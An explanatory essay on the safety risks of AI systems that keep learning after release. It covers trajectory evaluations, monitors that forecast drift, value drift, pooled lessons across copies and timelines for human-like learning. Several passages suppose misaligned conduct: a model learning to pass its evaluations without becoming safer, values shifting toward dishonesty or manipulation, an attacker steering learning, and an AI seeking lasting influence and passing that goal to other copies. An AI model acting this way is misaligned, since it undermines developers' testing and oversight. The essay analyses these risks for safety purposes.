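A machine that learned on the job would also bring dangers of its own. Developers now run most of their safety tests before release, and the results remain useful because the weights stay the same. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, describe a system's behaviour with an internal state z, which includes its weights, memories and recent conversation. The probability of an output y to an input x is

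p( y | z, x )

A system that doesn't adapt starts from the same state every time, so its developer can test the behaviour users will get. Each experience changes a continual learner's state, so the same question can get a different answer next month. This already happens to some extent when a product carries notes between sessions, even though its weights stay fixed. Changes to the weights would add to the problem and be harder to read than notes.

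A model that learns from its conversations could become less safe through ordinary use. Pacchiardi and colleagues imagine a medical assistant that learns to be more empathetic and loses its ability to reason about patients' privacy. An attacker could also steer the learning through a series of requests that each look harmless. The researchers base these worries partly on results from fine-tuning. In one case, rewarding a model for a "Nerdy" personality made it mention goblins more often. More seriously, training models to misbehave in one narrow way has made them misbehave in unrelated ways.

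In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a keynote at a conference on lifelong learning, Chan (2025) points out that existing evaluations are too expensive to repeat constantly. She imagines every Fortune 500 company having its own model that updates every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day. In another scenario, half of all adults have a personal assistant that keeps learning about their lives, which would mean billions of different models.

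Repeatedly testing continual learners could also make the tests less reliable, because a model that learns from its evaluations may get better at passing them without getting safer. Chan suggests two checks that take fewer resources and might still work. One is a separate program that screens the model's behaviour while people use it. The other is to test for properties that should never change. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even if the laws change. She notes that nobody has yet applied either method to continual learners and that they are probably not sufficient.

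Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system changes as well as how it behaves at release. Before release, evaluators would put copies through long series of simulated sessions, measuring their abilities and tendencies at intervals. They would then use the records to train a monitor that predicts how a deployed copy will change. The monitor could warn the developer before the copy became dangerous.

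Such predictions might not reach very far ahead. In weather forecasting, small errors in the starting measurements grow until they ruin the forecast, and continual learners might behave in a similar way. If the error doubles every D sessions, a forecast stays useful for about

D × log₂( largest acceptable error / initial error )

sessions. Suppose D is 10 and the forecaster can accept an error 1,000 times the initial one. The forecast lasts about 100 sessions. Measuring the starting state 1,000 times more accurately would extend it only to about 200. A system might also have stable patterns of behaviour that simulated experience never reaches, so a clean record in testing could miss a bad one.

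The paper acknowledges that it is unclear whether these problems are serious in practice. It suggests that developers could avoid some of them by limiting how much a system can learn before the next full test, and by pausing or undoing its learning when predictions become unreliable. Both measures would make the system less like a human employee, so developers might have to give up some usefulness to keep it testable.

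### Values that drift

New experience might change an AI's goals as well as its abilities. The online essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways this could happen.

The first is that work can reward bad behavior. People who bill by the hour may become less honest about their time, and salespeople may get better at manipulation. A company can choose a model's training tasks carefully before release, but a model that learns on the job is in effect being trained further, and the objective is whatever the job rewards.

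An AI might also revise its values by thinking about them. An agent trained to be helpful, honest and harmless may meet a case where these values conflict, and decide that one matters more than the others. At present, such a conclusion usually disappears when the session ends. A continual learner could keep it, apply it to later cases and build further conclusions on it. Some of the resulting changes might be improvements, as when people extend their moral concern to animals, but the developer would find the changes hard to predict.

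Finally, values could spread from one copy of a model to another through shared memories or weight changes. An AI that wanted lasting influence would have a reason to pass that desire on, so it might spread more easily than other values.

These are mostly arguments by analogy, and no one has observed a widely used AI acquiring dangerous long-term goals through its work. The essay expresses cautious optimism that better training of a model's character will make that character harder to change, and suggests that a company could regularly repeat some of this training after release. The danger is much smaller if people can read what the system has learned and limit how far it can depart from the version they tested. Plain-text notes are safer in both respects than changes to the weights, although an AI could copy its notes elsewhere more easily than its weights.

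### Lessons that every copy learns

Unlike human employees, who learn individually, copies of an AI could combine what they learn. In his June 2025 essay, Patel described the result as one AI learning to do every job in the world. He thought such a system might soon become a superintelligence even if its learning method did not improve further. He expected something like an intelligence explosion spread across the economy, even without AI that builds its own successors.

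Mistakes would spread in the same way. Suppose 100,000 copies are at work and each has a one-in-a-million chance per day of learning something dangerous. If every copy keeps its own memory, about 37 of them will have learned it after a year. If the developer combines all their lessons without checking them, the first case will come after about ten days on average, and then every copy will have it. An attacker could then corrupt all the copies by deceiving only one.

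Pooling also has a safety advantage, because the developer can check one shared update more thoroughly than 100,000 private ones. Samuel Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* gives an economic reason to expect shared updates first. Companies run models cheaply by processing many users' requests in one batch on the same weights, and separate weights for each user would lose much of this saving. Early products are therefore more likely to use updates that developers compute offline and distribute to many users. That would leave time for testing, provided competition doesn't push developers to skip it. Shared memories that update immediately and that nobody can read would be far more dangerous.

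### How much warning would there be?

If someone discovered how to make machines learn as efficiently as people, the computing power to use the discovery would already exist. By Ryan Greenblatt's figures, a single large training run has enough computing power for over 3,000 human lifetimes of learning, so the first machine to learn this way might far exceed human ability by the end of its training run.

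This argument depends on how the lifetimes combine. If a lifetime is a billion seconds, or 32 years, and the training run takes 100 days, the computers could run about 390,000 learners at human speed. Each would have 100 days of experience at the end. To produce something superhuman, the learners would have to pool what they learned, or a smaller number would have to run much faster. The same computers could run about 3,300 learners at 116 times human speed, which would give each one 32 years of experience.

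The surplus would also shrink if efficient learning took more computation, as Greenblatt points out. A method that learned as much from each experience as a person does, but used 100 times as much computation, would leave room for about 33 lifetimes rather than 3,300. Text is plentiful enough even for 3,300 lifetimes, which at 200 million words each need about 660 billion words, far fewer than developers already use. But there is no comparable stock of lawsuits or laboratory experiments, and more computing power can't supply them or make them go faster. A sudden jump is therefore most plausible in fields like mathematics and programming, including the kind of hacking that a computer can simulate.

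In his figures, Greenblatt assumes that the discovery would belong to companies with enormous data centres. Byrnes thinks that brain-like AI could train from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, and that tens of thousands of groups around the world could then build superintelligence. If so, governments would gain little by monitoring large data centres. Byrnes doesn't defend his hardware estimate in that essay, and it is far below most others. But many organisations could afford even the amount of computation that Greenblatt estimates for a lifetime, which a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* priced at roughly $200,000 now and about $30,000 in five years.

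Patel expected much more warning. He thought competition would push companies to release each advance quickly, so the public would see a "broken early version" of continual learning long before one that learned like a person. Most technologies work badly at first. Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* suggests that progress could also be gradual because developers could combine a new method with existing LLMs. The combination might improve step by step, whereas a completely new system would appear all at once.

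Clumsy early learners would help people prepare only if they behaved like the later ones. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues that they probably would not. In a system with only a little general intelligence, the old specialised procedures would still produce most of the behaviour, so safety researchers might end up learning how to control those procedures instead. The essay also suggests that LLMs may already have far more computing power than a minimal general intelligence would need, so the weak stage could pass within a few steps of one training run. This depends on its claim that generality is all or nothing. If continual learning improves by degrees, as memory and context have so far, Patel's expectation is more reasonable. He expected people to see a solution approaching, but he also expected rapid change once the problem was solved.

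Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes often about AI, argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that even a sceptic about LLMs can't count on having much time. Suppose AGI needs a discovery as important as the transformer, the network design behind LLMs. Researchers introduced it in 2017, nine years before he wrote. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. In a simple mathematical version that matches his figures, the chance of a comparable discovery within the next t years is

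t / (a + t)

where a is the number of years since the last one. With a = 9, the chance reaches 25% after three years and 50% after nine. For a discovery as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, it reaches 25% after a little over five years.

Alexander adds that the new method would need less time to mature than the transformer did. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time building larger models, and they now have the computers to train them. He also thinks companies have little reason to pursue other methods while LLMs keep improving. If progress stopped, they would try proposals researchers had already published, and he expects one of these to restore progress after a few months of confusion.

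His essay is a strong reply to anyone who infers safety directly from the limits of LLMs, but its dates depend heavily on the year he counts from. Researchers identified catastrophic forgetting in 1989. If a is the 37 years that problem has gone without a general solution, the same formula gives a 25% chance of solving it only after 12 years. The last step also assumes that at least one published proposal would still work in very large networks. Still, a 25% chance after 12 years is not small for an event that could leave people very little time to respond.

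Someone who is unsure whether human-like learning is necessary therefore has to prepare for two different problems. Tests for individual dangerous skills, protection against misuse and limits on what agents can access are useful either way, because existing systems already need them. Safety work on systems that keep learning is more urgent if human-like learning is necessary, and it has to start before such learning is invented, since there may be little time afterwards.

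| | If human-like learning is not needed | If human-like learning is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Testing each version before release, with its tools and notes, can find most dangers. A low score for learning is no reason to skip tests of hacking or biology. | Present systems still need those tests. For a continual learner, evaluators must also study how it changes as it gains experience. |
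| Monitoring after release | Developers mainly watch for misuse and for agents that exceed their instructions, and repeat the full tests for each new version. | Developers must also track what each system learns, check lessons before sharing them between copies, and be able to undo them. |
| Time to prepare | Probably short, but tests of successive versions give some warning. | Possibly longer, but it could end suddenly, and trends in present models would give little warning of the date. |
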